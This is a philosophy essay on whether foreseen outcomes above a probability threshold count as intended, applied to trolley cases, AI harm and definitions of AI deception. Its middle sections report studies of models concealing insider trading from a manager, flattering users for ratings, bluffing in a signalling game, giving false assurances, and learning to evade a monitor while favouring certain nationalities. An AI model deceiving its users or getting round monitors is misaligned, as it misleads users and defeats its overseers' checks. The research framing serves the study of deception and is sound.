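Absolutists may still need a probability threshold even if they forbid only *intentional* harm to the innocent. People can be certain of their own aims, so this rule may not need a threshold for how likely the harm is, but it may need one for how likely the victims are to be innocent. Huemer objects that a bomber who kills a city's inhabitants to frighten the enemy may not care whether they are innocent. He would have been just as satisfied if they had all been soldiers, so he can say that he never aimed to harm innocent people. To condemn him, absolutists have to extend the rule to intentionally harming people whom one has good reason to think innocent. They must then decide how probable innocence has to be.

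Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, argue that a threshold leads to contradictory advice. Tarsney (2018), in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, restates their case. In their example, two skiers are about to set off separate avalanches, each of which will kill ten people. The only way to save each group is to shoot the skier who threatens it. A moral theory requires shooting a skier who is trying to kill, but absolutely forbids shooting one who is endangering people innocently. Each skier has the same probability of being innocent, slightly below the threshold t, and one's innocence is independent of the other's.

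Suppose t is 0.05 and each skier has a 0.04 chance of being innocent. The theory then favours shooting each skier individually but forbids shooting both, because the probability that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or about 0.078. This conflicts with Huemer's principle "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong", on which, if each of two acts is right whether or not one does the other, doing both is right.

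The same thing happens with C. Suppose two blasts at a quarry each have an independent 0.8 chance of cracking the wall of a different house. At C = 0.95, setting off either blast alone doesn't count as intentionally damaging a house. But the probability that at least one wall cracks is 0.96 if both are set off, so setting off both does count.

One response is to apply the threshold to whole sequences, so that shooting the first skier makes it wrong to shoot the second. Huemer replies with the example of criminal trials. Suppose courts convict only if the probability of innocence is below one thousandth of t, which is one in 20,000 when t is 0.05. A million convictions at that limit would still punish about 50 innocent people on average, and almost certainly at least one. A threshold on the whole sequence would therefore forbid almost any system of criminal justice.

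It would also make the standard of proof depend on the past. In Huemer's example, one jury may need to be only 95% sure of guilt, while another needs to be 99% sure because it has already convicted someone who had a 4% chance of being innocent. If the sequence also included other people's actions, each conviction anywhere would raise the standard for every later jury.

Judging an agent by what it knows when it acts removes this dependence on the past. A van that has made 2,994 trips still has a 0.001 chance of damaging a car on the next one. The earlier trips either caused damage or did not, and the next trip cannot change that. The risks accumulate only for someone who commits to the whole series in advance. But then a dispatcher that approves 3,000 trips at once counts as intending some damage, while one that approves the same trips one by one does not.

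### What counts as one choice

In one version of Jackson and Smith's example, the shooter is so skilled that a single bullet could kill both skiers. If one shot is one act, it exceeds the threshold, although two separate shots would each have been allowed. It seems odd that whether the killings are allowed should depend on the number of bullets.

Tarsney answers that the shooter makes two choices even with one bullet, because the shooter controls each skier's fate separately. A moral theory of this kind should judge each choice by its own risk, and a combination only by the choices that make it up. Tarsney supports this by pointing out that such theories do not trade one choice off against another. They forbid a person from telling a lie now even if it would prevent that person from telling five lies later.

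This account fits the constructed cases quite well. A dispatcher that could cancel any single trip makes 3,000 choices on Monday, even if it approves them all with one command. The man with the rifle makes only one choice, since he cannot decide separately about each member of the crowd. If one switch sets off both quarry blasts and nothing else can, setting them off is only one choice, with a risk of 0.96.

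The weakness is that the verdict depends on options the agent does not use. If the shooter can only kill both skiers with one bullet or kill neither, there is a single choice, and Tarsney's account forbids firing. If the shooter could also shoot them separately, firing the same bullet is permissible. Tarsney calls this result extremely counterintuitive but thinks the alternatives are worse. It also creates a loophole for artificial agents, because a designer could turn one forbidden choice into 3,000 permitted ones by adding 3,000 separate controls that nobody ever uses.

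Tarsney describes a series of small changes to show why absolutists must draw an awkward line somewhere. It seems permissible to run a 0.01 risk of killing an innocent person in order to save ten. If so, a thousand people may each do this independently, although the probability that an innocent person dies is then about 0.99996. One person may presumably do it a thousand times over a lifetime, or a thousand times at once, or with a master button that has the same effect as a thousand separate ones. Next, the separate buttons disappear, and then the risks become linked so that exactly ten innocent people will die. Finally, the agent learns their names, so that pressing the button means knowingly killing those ten to save 10,000.

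Tarsney thinks that the least implausible place to stop is where the separate buttons disappear, since a thousand choices then become one. Someone applying C has an easier task than the absolutist, because a finding of oblique intent does not have to mean that the act is forbidden. An agent that presses the master button knows that it will almost certainly kill somebody, but it can both obliquely intend a death and have a justification. The series does show that the finding cannot depend on knowing who the victims are, because learning ten victims' names changes very little about what the agent is prepared to do.

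### What each person can object to

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) give a different reply to Jackson and Smith in *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty*. They argue that a threshold avoids the paradox if the prohibition rests on what each individual is entitled to object to. The first skier can object to the probability that he is an innocent man about to be shot, but the danger to the second skier gives him no further objection. If each skier's objection is too weak to forbid shooting him, then shooting both is permissible, whether with one bullet or two.

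This gives a good reason not to add up the risks from the vans. The owner of a parked car can object to the danger to that car, but 2,999 trips down other streets do not strengthen the objection.

It also suggests an exception for repeated risks to the same person. If both quarry blasts threaten the same house, its owner faces a 0.96 probability of a cracked wall and can object to that total. Huemer points out that the original paradox then returns, since each blast is permissible but the pair is not. He grants that this may be less troubling because such cases are rarer. For oblique intent, the exception seems right if the quarry's operators plan both blasts together, because they then foresee that they will almost certainly damage that house.

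However, applying a risk limit to each person separately gives very bad results when chance selects the victims. In an example from Huemer, the limit is 10%, and a soldier has three ways to end a war, two of which are relevant here. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant. Or he can have a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it with a nuclear missile, killing a million innocent people. Each inhabitant of the ten cities faces a risk of exactly 10%, which is within the limit, so the rule allows the missile but forbids the shot.

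The man who fires into the crowd benefits from the same mistake. The soldier has also let a computer make the draw, and once it has chosen, the people in that city have no chance of escape. A threshold for oblique intent should therefore combine the risks to all the possible victims of a single choice, but not the risks to the victims of separate choices. The objections of individuals explain why separate risks to different people do not add up, but they can't explain why the soldier intends to kill somebody, which depends on what he foresees.

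### One reply, one policy or one release

For a deployed AI system, the threshold could be applied to a single reply, the policy that produces the replies, or the developer's decision to release the system. Suppose each answer from a medical chatbot has an independent 0.0001 chance of leading someone to harm themselves. No single answer comes near the threshold, but over a million answers the developer should expect about 100 people to come to harm, and it is practically certain that at least one will.

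If the chatbot is an agent at all, it chooses a reply, so we should assess its intentions by what it has reason to expect from that reply. It did not choose its policy, which the developer's training produced. The developer chose to train and release the system, so what the developer foresaw about all million answers is relevant to the developer's intentions, not to the chatbot's.

If C applied to releases as it does to replies, almost every developer of a widely used product, and every car manufacturer, would obliquely intend to hurt somebody. In *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012), the legal scholar Kenneth Simons addresses this problem by distinguishing knowledge that an act will harm a particular victim from statistical knowledge, which is knowledge that a large activity or a long series of acts will almost certainly harm someone. For example, a builder who takes on enough projects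 can be practically certain that some worker will be seriously injured. Simons argues that acting with statistical knowledge is usually much less culpable than acting with knowledge of the first kind, and that exposing more people to an acceptable risk does not by itself make imposing that risk equivalent to knowingly harming someone.

This seems right for the chatbot, because its benefits grow along with its harms. If one answer does enough good to justify a risk of 0.0001, a million such answers do a million times as much good. If one answer does not, we can call releasing the chatbot reckless or negligent without finding intention. Tarsney's way of counting choices is less helpful here. Under it, a developer who can block individual answers makes a million choices, while one who cannot makes only one. A developer could therefore avoid a finding of oblique intent by building a filter and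 leaving it switched off.

Statistical knowledge is more serious when the separate acts would themselves count. Suppose a company sells the farm system with its mixed policy to two farms. The probability that at least one neighbour loses their bees is 1 − 0.109², or about 0.988. The company knows that its product will very probably spray and that any spraying will almost certainly kill the bees, so this case differs from a slight risk that becomes near-certain through repetition. Randomising might have kept the policy below C for one orchard, but it doesn't protect the company once it sells the system widely.

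A low average can also hide answers of this kind. Suppose almost all of the chatbot's expected 100 harms come from 101 questions about one drug, for which it recommends a dangerous dose, and each of those answers causes harm with probability 0.99. The average over a million answers is still about 0.0001. But the chatbot receives the question before it replies, so the question is part of what it has observed, just as the random seed is for the farm system. Whether the chatbot foresees the harm depends on what it has learned about the drug. If the developer has found the fault and releases the chatbot anyway, the developer knows which answers will cause harm, so the low average does not excuse the release.

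## How verdicts about deception change

A chatbot can be almost certain that an answer will mislead its reader, yet have nothing to gain from misleading anyone. Whether it deceives the reader then depends on whether deception requires intention and, if so, what counts as intended. Researchers do not always say which view they take. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* reports that 39% of the 18 papers in an earlier review of deceptive algorithms in games gave no formal definition of deception.

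### A bluff in a signalling game

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, start from the idea that to deceive someone is intentionally to cause them to have a false belief that one does not hold oneself. They apply it to causal models of games, which are causal models with more than one agent. An agent S deceives a target T about a proposition φ if:

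1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
2. T believes φ, and φ is false.
3. S does not believe φ.

The first condition refers to T's decision because the definition relies on inferring beliefs from behaviour. T believes φ if it acts as it would after observing that φ is true, and would have acted differently after observing that φ is false. Sahbane and colleagues use the familiar counterfactual test for intention.

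In the main example, a defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1. The defender knows which it is, but the attacker does not. The defender either defends or retreats, and the attacker sees this before deciding whether to attack. The defender gets 2 if the attacker does not attack. It also gets 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. The attacker wants to attack only a weak defender.

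In equilibrium, the defender always defends, and the attacker attacks only if it sees a retreat. The defender's policy is worth

0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9

The honest policy, retreating when weak, would be worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, because the attacker would attack after a retreat. If the attacker would hold off anyway, the honest policy would be worth 3, and the defender would prefer it. The defender therefore intends the attacker to hold off.

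Suppose the defender is weak. The attacker holds off, as it would if it had seen proof of strength, and it would have attacked if it had seen proof of weakness. So it falsely believes that the defender is strong. The defender does not believe this, because it defends whether it is strong or weak, and its behaviour therefore does not depend on being strong. All three conditions hold, so the weak defender deceives the attacker.

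The third condition requires only that the deceiver lacks the belief. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a paper about research on AI "scheming", also requires that the deceiver privately keeps an accurate representation of the facts. The weak defender would meet this stricter requirement, since it has observed its own weakness. A model that makes up a citation without representing whether the work exists would meet the third condition but not the stricter requirement.

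Sahbane and colleagues used the definition to build a shield, which checks a policy in every setting and rejects it if the defender deceives the attacker in any of them. Their agent learned to bluff without the shield and learned the honest policy with it. They also tried removing the defender's influence on the attacker's decision during training. This worked in the war game, but it also removed honest influence, so it failed in a second game where the agent could earn a reward only by informing a player who was betting on a number.

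### A defender with nothing to gain

In a constructed variant, the defender cares only about holding a bridge. Its payoff is 1 for defending and 0 for retreating, regardless of its strength or what the attacker does. The defender is still weak with probability 0.1, and the attacker behaves as before.

Always defending is now worth 1, and retreating when weak is worth 0.9. Retreating when weak would still be worth only 0.9 if the attacker were guaranteed to hold off, so the defender does not intend the attacker to hold off. Under direct intent, the defender therefore deceives nobody, even though a weak defender misleads the attacker exactly as the bluffer did.

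A threshold version of the definition would let foresight satisfy the first condition. With o again standing for everything the agent has observed, it would also satisfy that condition when

P(T believes φ, and φ is false | a, o) > C

The verdict then depends on when one assesses the probability:

| When one assesses the probability | Probability that the attacker wrongly thinks the defender strong | Verdict at C = 0.95 |
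|---|---|---|
| Over the whole policy | 0.1 | No deception |
| Once the defender knows it is weak | 1 | Deception |
| Once the defender knows it is strong | 0 | No deception |

The success test gives the same figures, because the defender always achieves its aim of defending. The comparative test does not clear the weak defender of deception either, since retreating would have revealed the truth to the attacker. If the test uses what an agent knows when it acts, as it should for random draws, the weak defender counts as deceiving the attacker.

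That verdict is harsh on someone who merely stays at their post. A shield built on the threshold definition would make a weak defender give up the bridge so that an enemy could have accurate beliefs. The defender also does little to create the false belief. An attacker who had seen nothing would already assign a probability of 0.9 to the defender being strong and would not attack, so defending only leaves that belief uncorrected.

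Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, list considerations that affect how serious a deception is, including whether the other party has a right to know and the trust between the two. An attacker has no right to know how weak its target is. A threshold rule for deception therefore seems to need a list of people the agent owes the truth to, much as a threshold rule for harm needs a list of harms.

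### A simplification, some flattery and a long report

A chatbot does owe its users the truth, at least about what they ask. The following constructed cases keep C at 0.95.

A user asks how accurate a screening test is, and the chatbot replies that it gives the right result for 99% of people. This is true, but only one person in a thousand has the disease, so about 91% of those who test positive are healthy. The chatbot knows this fact and leaves it out only to keep the answer short. It expects 97% of readers to conclude wrongly that a positive result almost certainly means disease.

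The chatbot would give the same short answer if every reader were sure to understand it, so it does not directly intend the misunderstanding. The misunderstanding has a probability of 0.97, which passes the threshold. If a longer answer would mislead only 20% of readers, the misunderstanding also passes the comparative test. The chatbot therefore deceives the reader under the threshold version but not under direct intent. If the user has said that she is a statistician, the chatbot should expect her to understand, and neither version counts the answer as deceptive.

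Under direct intent, whether flattery counts as deception depends on why users reward it. Suppose a user shares a business plan that the chatbot considers hopeless, and the chatbot calls it excellent to get a good rating. If users give good ratings because they believe the praise, their belief is a means to the rating, and the chatbot intends it even if only 30% of users believe it. If users reward the warm tone whether or not they believe the praise, the belief is a side effect, and the chatbot does not directly intend it. Under the threshold version, the flattery in this second case counts as deception if 97% of users believe the praise but not if 60% do.

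The third case is a report with 100 claims, each of which the model considers 97% likely to be true. If errors are independent, the probability that the report contains at least one is

1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.952

A reader who trusts every claim will almost certainly believe something false, so that outcome passes the threshold. It would not have passed if the report had been two claims shorter.

Deception has to be about a particular proposition φ, and the deceiver must not itself believe φ. The model believes each of its 100 claims, so none of them counts as deception. The belief condition would also clear a flatterer that had come to share the user's opinion of the plan, and a chatbot that misunderstood the screening test in the same way as its readers.

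For a single proposition φ, the condition adds almost nothing to the threshold. The probability that a reader believes φ *and* φ is false can't be higher than the probability that φ is false. An agent who puts the first probability above 0.95 therefore gives φ less than a 5% chance of being true and can hardly believe it. The condition matters much more under direct intent, where it keeps a sincere teacher from counting as deceptive for wanting pupils to believe something that happens to be wrong. Under a threshold, it matters mainly when someone has combined many possible errors into one outcome.

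The threshold version still counts the report as deceptive if readers are sure to believe that *every* claim in it is true. The model gives that proposition a probability of only 0.048, so it does not believe it. But experienced readers expect a long report to contain a mistake or two. If only half of them think the report has no mistakes, the probability of the false belief is about 0.48. A sentence at the front saying that a few claims are probably wrong would reduce that probability further.

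| Case | Direct intent only | With a threshold of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak defender who bluffs | Deception | Deception |
| Weak defender who only wants the bridge | None | Deception |
| True answer that 97% misunderstand | None | Deception |
| Flattery that earns ratings by being believed | Deception | Deception |
| Flattery that earns ratings by its tone, believed by 97% | None | Deception |
| Flattery by a model that shares the user's opinion | None | None |
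| Report, about any one of its claims | None | None |
| Report, about being free of errors, if all readers believe that | None | Deception |

### Deceit that one foresees but does not intend

According to Williams and colleagues, the standard philosophical view is that deception requires an intention to cause a false belief, so misleading someone by accident is not deception. The chatbot's simplified answer is harder to classify, because the chatbot neither aims to cause the misunderstanding nor causes it by accident.

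Alexander Pruss argues in *Deceit and Double Effect* (2021) that if foreseeing a false belief were the same as intending it, people would deceive one another in almost every conversation. Someone who learns a truth, p, usually already has some false belief, q. He will now probably believe "p and q", which is a new false belief. Pruss holds that foreseeing a false belief does differ from intending it, and that merely foreseen deceit matters very little morally.

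The argument applies directly to the threshold version. Suppose a user mentions that he thinks the Earth is flat and then asks what day it is. The chatbot says that it is Tuesday, knowing that he will then believe "it is Tuesday and the Earth is flat". The chatbot does not believe this, and he would not have believed it if the chatbot had said nothing. The answer meets every condition for deception in the threshold version, even though telling someone the day is not deception.

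Someone who replied to Pruss suggested not counting the false part twice. The user already believed that the Earth was flat, and the chatbot added only a truth. A threshold rule could likewise ignore falsehoods that merely combine an old error with a new truth. The chatbot would then not count as deceptive, but the exception would not cover the screening test, where the reader's mistake is new.

Teaching raises the same problem as the screening test. Pruss points out that children who first hear about particles imagine small, hard, round objects, and that teachers expect this. He is willing to call this deceit, though harmless on balance because the lesson conveys more important truths. On this approach, the chatbot could deceive its reader and still be justified in giving the short answer. But brevity looks like a poor justification when 97% of readers misunderstand what they asked about.

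Pruss also suggests a middle position, that deceit requires foreseeing the false belief but not intending it. He imagines a pupil who raises her hand to ask to leave the room just as the teacher has asked a question. It seems natural to say that the pupil accidentally deceives the teacher. Pruss infers that "deceive" normally suggests intention but doesn't require it. If so, someone could accept the threshold for deception and still deny that near-certain foresight is intention, by defining deception as *knowingly* causing a false belief. The Model Penal Code takes a similar approach to murder, which can be committed knowingly as well as purposely.

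Vladimir Krstić (2023), in *Lying*, argues that many lies philosophers thought involved no intention to deceive do involve one, which is sometimes oblique. This could cover a witness who gives false evidence only because a gang is watching, and who knows that the jury will believe it. Krstić also counts intentions to sustain a false belief that someone already has as intentions to deceive, so the attacker's prior opinion would not by itself excuse a bluffing defender.

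Krstić's later account no longer requires deception to be intended. According to *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception* (2024), behaviour is deceptive if and only if its function is to mislead. Animals and plants can therefore deceive without intending anything, and a person can deceive unintentionally without doing so by accident. In *Deception and Self-Deception* (2025), Krstić applies the idea to people who deceive themselves. Requiring intention is especially awkward in their case because they would know their own plan.

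On a functional account, how often an answer misleads does not settle whether it is deceptive. The function of the short answer about screening is to inform people quickly, even though it mostly fails. If training reinforced the flattery *because* users believed it, its function may well be to mislead, even if the chatbot had no intentions and fooled only a minority.

### Benefit in place of intention

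In *AI Deception*, the broadest recent survey of the subject, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) also leave intention out of their definition of deception, but they use benefit in its place. They borrow the definition from the study of animal signals. On their definition, a signal is deceptive if the receiver forms a belief that differs from the signaller's own, acts rationally on that belief, and so gives the signaller an actual or potential gain.

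This separates the two weak defenders without relying on what either intends, because the bluffer gains when the attacker holds off and the defender who only wants the bridge does not. The result matches the verdict from direct intent but not the one from the probability threshold.

However, Chen and colleagues allow the gain to be indirect and long-term. A reader who wrongly thinks she has understood the screening test may be pleased and come back, which benefits the chatbot's developer and perhaps the chatbot. Model errors often have such effects. For example, a made-up reference can impress a user even when the model produced it only because it lacked the real one.

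They exclude these cases by looking for three signs of strategy. The signal should become more likely as its benefit to the signaller grows, recur in similar contexts, and demonstrably affect what the receiver believes and does. An occasional error that happens to please the user lacks the first two signs, as does a system that is indifferent to the truth, if its gains are accidental.

The first sign, that a signal becomes more likely when it brings a greater benefit, is close to the behavioural test for direct intent, so it reintroduces much of what the definition had left out. The short answer about screening would not show this sign if the chatbot gave it whether or not misunderstandings brought users back. In practice, the definition is therefore likely to miss most of the near-certain side effects that a threshold would catch.

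It also differs from the definition in causal games on failed attempts to deceive. Suppose a strong defender wrongly believes it is weak and bluffs, and the attacker correctly concludes that the defender is strong. Sahbane and colleagues would find no deception, because the attacker's belief is true. Chen and colleagues would find deception, because they require only that the attacker's belief differ from the defender's.

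### Whether the misleading effect explains the output

Shkolnikov objects to inferring deceit from outputs alone in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026). He describes a system that tosses one coin to decide whether it says it will trade on inside information, and another to decide whether it says it will admit this. A quarter of the time, it produces "I will trade on insider information. I will not admit this to the user." The output looks deceitful, but the system did not select the concealment for its effect on anyone. Biasing the coins would make the output more common, but the system still would not be selecting it for its effect.

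Shkolnikov holds that deceit requires an intent to mislead, so he asks whether the prospect of misleading someone causes the system to prefer the false answer. He tested this on two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, using a scenario from earlier research. In it, a trading system called Alpha receives a tip about a merger and trades on it. Someone later asks whether it had received non-public information before the announcement. In one version, Amy, the manager who will read the reply, knows only what Alpha reports. In the other, she has already seen the tip.

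Both models preferred concealment more when Amy did not know, even though money was not at stake:

| Wording of the question | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 33 points | 13 points |
| Positive | 59 points | 25 points |
| Negative | 8 points | 1 point |

The figures are percentage-point increases in the preference for concealment. Amy's knowledge made a difference, which is good evidence that the chance to mislead her affected the models. The size of the difference depended heavily on the wording.

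The same experiment could be run on the screening test by telling the chatbot that its reader already knows the disease is rare. If the chatbot still gives the short answer, the misunderstanding does not explain the answer, which agrees with the verdict under direct intent. The experiment can detect an aim to mislead, but it cannot distinguish oblique intent from ignorance, because a chatbot that foresees the misunderstanding and does not care would respond the same way as one that never thought about the reader.

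The direction of any change also matters. A considerate chatbot would add the explanation for exactly the readers who needed it. Its output would depend on what the reader knew, as the models' replies to Amy did, but its aim would be to prevent a false belief.

Shkolnikov also asked where the deceptive strategy came from. Giving the models a motive for concealment had much less effect than telling them to attribute the trade to public analysis. The explicit instruction raised the preference for concealment by a further 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. He concludes that the origin of any strategy the prompt does not supply remains unknown, since the models may have learned it in training. Applying a threshold rule would not require knowing the origin, because an agent can foresee that its reply will mislead Amy whoever thought of the plan.

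### What evaluators would have to measure

To apply a threshold to an answer, an evaluator needs to know three things about the model when it gave that answer:

- whether it believed the proposition in question;
- how probable it thought it that the reader would come to believe it;
- how probable that would have been if it had given another available answer.

To judge deception under a probability threshold, an evaluator has to establish how likely the model thought it was that someone would form a false belief, rather than whether the model aimed to cause that belief. This would be an advantage if the model's forecasts were easier to establish than its aims.

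Even the model's beliefs are hard to establish. Williams and colleagues describe attempts to read them from a model's internal activity, using simple classifiers that can tell from this activity whether a statement is true. Critics found that these classifiers did not generalise well, and argued that an internal state counts as a belief only if the system uses it to guide what it does. Later experiments addressed some of these objections, partly by changing the internal states and checking whether the outputs changed appropriately.

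Prompts can also change what a model believes. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, hoping to create a clear example of lying. But Gemini was then very hard to persuade that it was not Qwen, and telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They concluded that the prompt had probably changed what the model believed, in which case it was not lying.

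Other prompts seem to produce fiction. In one scenario from MASK, a published test of honesty, the model plays a secret service agent who has covered up a security breach, and the President asks whether everything is in order. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance and described its own rigid posture and unwavering gaze. Smith and colleagues asked several models whether they would expect such prompts in real use, and the larger and newer ones mostly judged them implausible. A model that treats a prompt as fiction could put the probability of causing a false belief close to zero, even though its assurance is false.

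A deliberately wrong answer may not mislead anyone either. In another test, a user asked a question about viruses and said that the correct answer would help build a bioweapon. Gemma 3 27B often chose a wrong option and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. An evaluator who looked only at the chosen option would count this as deception, even though the explanation makes the user unlikely to believe the wrong answer.

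Asking a model afterwards what it had expected the reader to think is unreliable, because the model may have produced the forecast only in response to the question. Shkolnikov demonstrated a similar problem by telling models to choose a number from 1 to 10 secretly and reply only "DONE". At that point every run had the same text and therefore the same internal state, so no run could contain a choice of its own. When he later asked for the number, the models still named one, and their answers varied across the ten options. When the prompt had fixed the secret choice in advance, the models gave that number about 99.9% of the probability.

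The model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, avoids this problem because it comes before the answer. Smith and colleagues consider an explicit statement of deceptive intent in that reasoning fairly clear evidence. But they warn that the reasoning does not always reflect what produced the answer, and that more capable models may be able to deceive without writing down their plans. Side effects are even harder to find in the reasoning, because a model does not have to plan or mention them.

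Complicated behaviour does not prove that a model has made a forecast either. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. Its reward favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of them. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have planned this or acquired a reflex. Smith and colleagues compare the model to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed to go out, because whining has led to playing in the garden. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, it is probably not tracking what the owner believes.

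Chen and colleagues class flattery as deception, but Smith and colleagues exclude it for a practical reason and search only for strategic deception. Developers can measure flattery from behaviour and train it away, but a model that was deceiving them strategically might undermine both the measurement and the training. The same reasoning suggests a more modest use for a threshold. Even without knowing what the model foresaw, developers can test how many readers misunderstand an answer and correct answers that mislead nearly everyone.

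The 97% from such a test is an observer's probability, not the model's. To judge intent, an evaluator could put the figure in the prompt and see whether the model still gives the short answer. Shkolnikov's models reliably recovered a fact stated in the prompt, so the model would probably have the forecast available when it answered. But if the prompt states how many readers will misunderstand, the model may also treat it as a test.

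## How verdicts about harm change

The doctrine of double effect holds that a person pursuing a good end may sometimes cause a serious harm as a foreseen side effect, even where it would be wrong to cause the same harm intentionally, as a means to that end. A threshold rule counts some foreseen harms as intended, so combining it with this doctrine could forbid acts that the doctrine now permits.

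### Diverting a trolley and pushing a bystander

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces the idea to the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas. He argued that someone may kill an attacker in self-defence, provided that they do not intend to kill and use no more force than they need. The entry also quotes a 1949 version by Joseph Mangan, which permits an act with a good and a bad effect only if it meets four conditions:

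1. The act is good in itself, or at least neutral.
2. The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
4. The agent has a proportionately serious reason for allowing the bad effect.

Even without a probability threshold, the certainty of a bad effect matters under the fourth condition, according to a summary of Catholic teaching that the encyclopedia cites. A doctor therefore needs a better reason for giving a treatment that will almost certainly kill than for giving one that might, but a good enough reason still satisfies the condition. A threshold would count the near-certain death as intended, so the treatment would fail the second condition whatever the doctor's reason.

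Many people think it permissible to divert a trolley from five people onto one, but wrong to push a bystander in front of it to save the five. If the agent gives the one person's death a probability of 0.99 in each case, the action test at C = 0.95 counts both deaths as intended. The comparative test does not separate the cases either, because each victim would have lived if the agent had done nothing. Under the threshold rule, diverting the trolley therefore breaks the second condition, as pushing the bystander does.

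Definitions of direct intent do not always distinguish the death of a bystander who is pushed from the death on the side track. Someone who pushes a bystander needs the body to stop the trolley but does not need the bystander to die. As with the looped track, a causal model with separate variables for the collision and the death counts only the collision as intended. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. The threshold counts the pushed bystander's death as intended, but it also counts the death on the side track.

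The philosopher Warren Quinn proposed a more selective solution, which depends on whether the agent deliberately involves the victim in something to benefit from that involvement. Every model in this table has separate variables for the collision and the death.

| Case | Collision directly intended? | Death directly intended? | Death intended with C = 0.95? | Agent uses the victim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
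| Diverting onto a side track | No | No | Yes | No |
| Diverting onto a loop, where one man's body stops the trolley | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pushing a bystander | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Someone who keeps the threshold could still permit the diversion by adding a justification, such as saving more lives than one takes. But pushing the bystander also kills one person and saves five. To forbid the push, the justification would have to depend on whether the agent used the victim. It would then rely on the same distinction between means and near-certain side effects that the threshold removed from intention.

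Not everyone thinks the doctrine deserves protecting. Judith Jarvis Thomson, whose articles made many of these cases well known, later argued that a bystander should not divert the trolley at all. The encyclopedia also raises the possibility that moral views shape descriptions of what an agent intends. Suppose someone diverts the trolley onto a workman to save a rare wildflower. People who say that this agent intends the workman's death, but that an agent who diverts it to save five people does not, may be letting their disapproval determine what they count as intended. Direct intent and the threshold both avoid this inconsistency, because direct intent counts the death as intended in neither case and the threshold counts it as intended in both.

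### What people infer about the man at the switch

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested how closely judgements of permissibility follow judgements of intention. They recruited 100 people online and told them about Hank, who diverts a trolley from a main track to a side track. Each track held one, two or five strangers, or Hank's brother. The researchers used 11 combinations, each with a single person on at least one track.

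Participants judged whether it was morally permissible for Hank to throw the switch, whether he threw it in order to kill whoever was on the side track, and whether he threw it in order not to kill whoever was on the main track. They also used a slider to rate whether Hank valued all lives equally or only those of loved ones.

Participants judged throwing the switch more permissible the more people it saved and the fewer it killed, and less permissible when it killed Hank's brother instead of a stranger. In every version, they were more willing to say that Hank acted to save people than that he acted to kill. They were most inclined to infer an intention to kill when he saved no more people than he killed, or when he sent the trolley towards his brother. If Hank is sure in every version that the people on the side track will die, a test based only on that probability gives the same verdict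 on all 11 versions.

The researchers' model predicts permissibility from two scores between 0 and 1. The first falls as an intention to harm becomes more likely, and the second rises with the net number of lives saved:

permissibility = 0.8 × intention score + 0.2 × lives score

The model's predictions correlated with the participants' answers at 0.97, where 1 would be perfect. The model had several adjustable parameters, but a simpler version with three still reached 0.95.

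Adding a threshold to this formula gives a rough idea of what would be lost. Suppose five people are on the main track and one is on the side track, and observers are sure Hank does not aim to kill. The intention score is then 0.89 and the lives score is 0.77, so the predicted permissibility is 0.87. If Hank's certainty that the one person will die counts as intending the death, the intention score falls to about 0.01 and the predicted permissibility to 0.16. The prediction would be 0.05 if Hank diverted the trolley from one person onto five. The model would therefore predict low permissibility in both cases, with little difference between saving a net four lives and losing a net four.

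The experiment is limited evidence for double effect. Nobody in it pushed anyone, and all 11 versions used an ordinary side track, so it did not compare harm as a means with harm as a side effect. For that comparison, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues rely on earlier work by John Mikhail, who found that people judge throwing the switch less permissible when the side track loops back. The number of deaths is the same in both cases, so this finding is better evidence that the distinction matters to people. Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018) likewise write that moral judgements can change dramatically with whether the agent intended the good effects or the bad ones. But participants who disapproved of Hank's action may have inferred a bad intention from their disapproval, so the correlation does not show which judgement came first.

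### The robot surgeon

The same issue arises in medical cases where no one is sacrificed for others. Suppose that in Ward and colleagues' robot surgeon example, the patient dies with probability 0.97 if the robot operates and with probability 1 if it does not. At a threshold of C = 0.95, the bare action test counts the death as intended, because 0.97 is above the threshold. This is wrong, since the robot operates to prevent the death.

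Ashton corrects the verdict by not counting the opposite of an aim as obliquely intended. The robot directly intends the patient to survive, so if the model has a single variable for whether the patient lives, the death is not obliquely intended, however probable it is.

The comparative test also does not count death as intended, and it does not depend on the robot's aim. Death has a probability of 0.97 with the operation and 1 without it, so operating makes death less likely. This independence from the aim matters if the designers reward the robot for removing tumours whether or not the patients survive. Death is then not the opposite of the robot's aim, because survival is not part of that aim, but the comparative test still excludes death from the intended effects.

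Both safeguards can fail in a more detailed model. Suppose the patient would live for another month without the operation, and the robot's aim is for the patient to be alive in a year. "The patient dies today" has a probability of 0.97 with the operation and almost zero without it, so it passes the comparative test. Dying today is also a separate variable from being alive in a year, so Ashton's exclusion does not literally apply. The exclusion should extend to any outcome that would itself prevent the aim, as dying today would. This would not excuse the thief whose explosive charge brings the ceiling down on a guard, because the guard's injury does not stop the thief from getting the money.

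Now suppose that a patient who survives will lose the ability to speak with probability 0.99, because of where the tumour is. Without the operation, the patient dies still able to speak.

| Outcome | With the operation | If the patient survives | Without the operation | Action or success test | With either safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.97 | 0 | 1 | Counts | Does not count |
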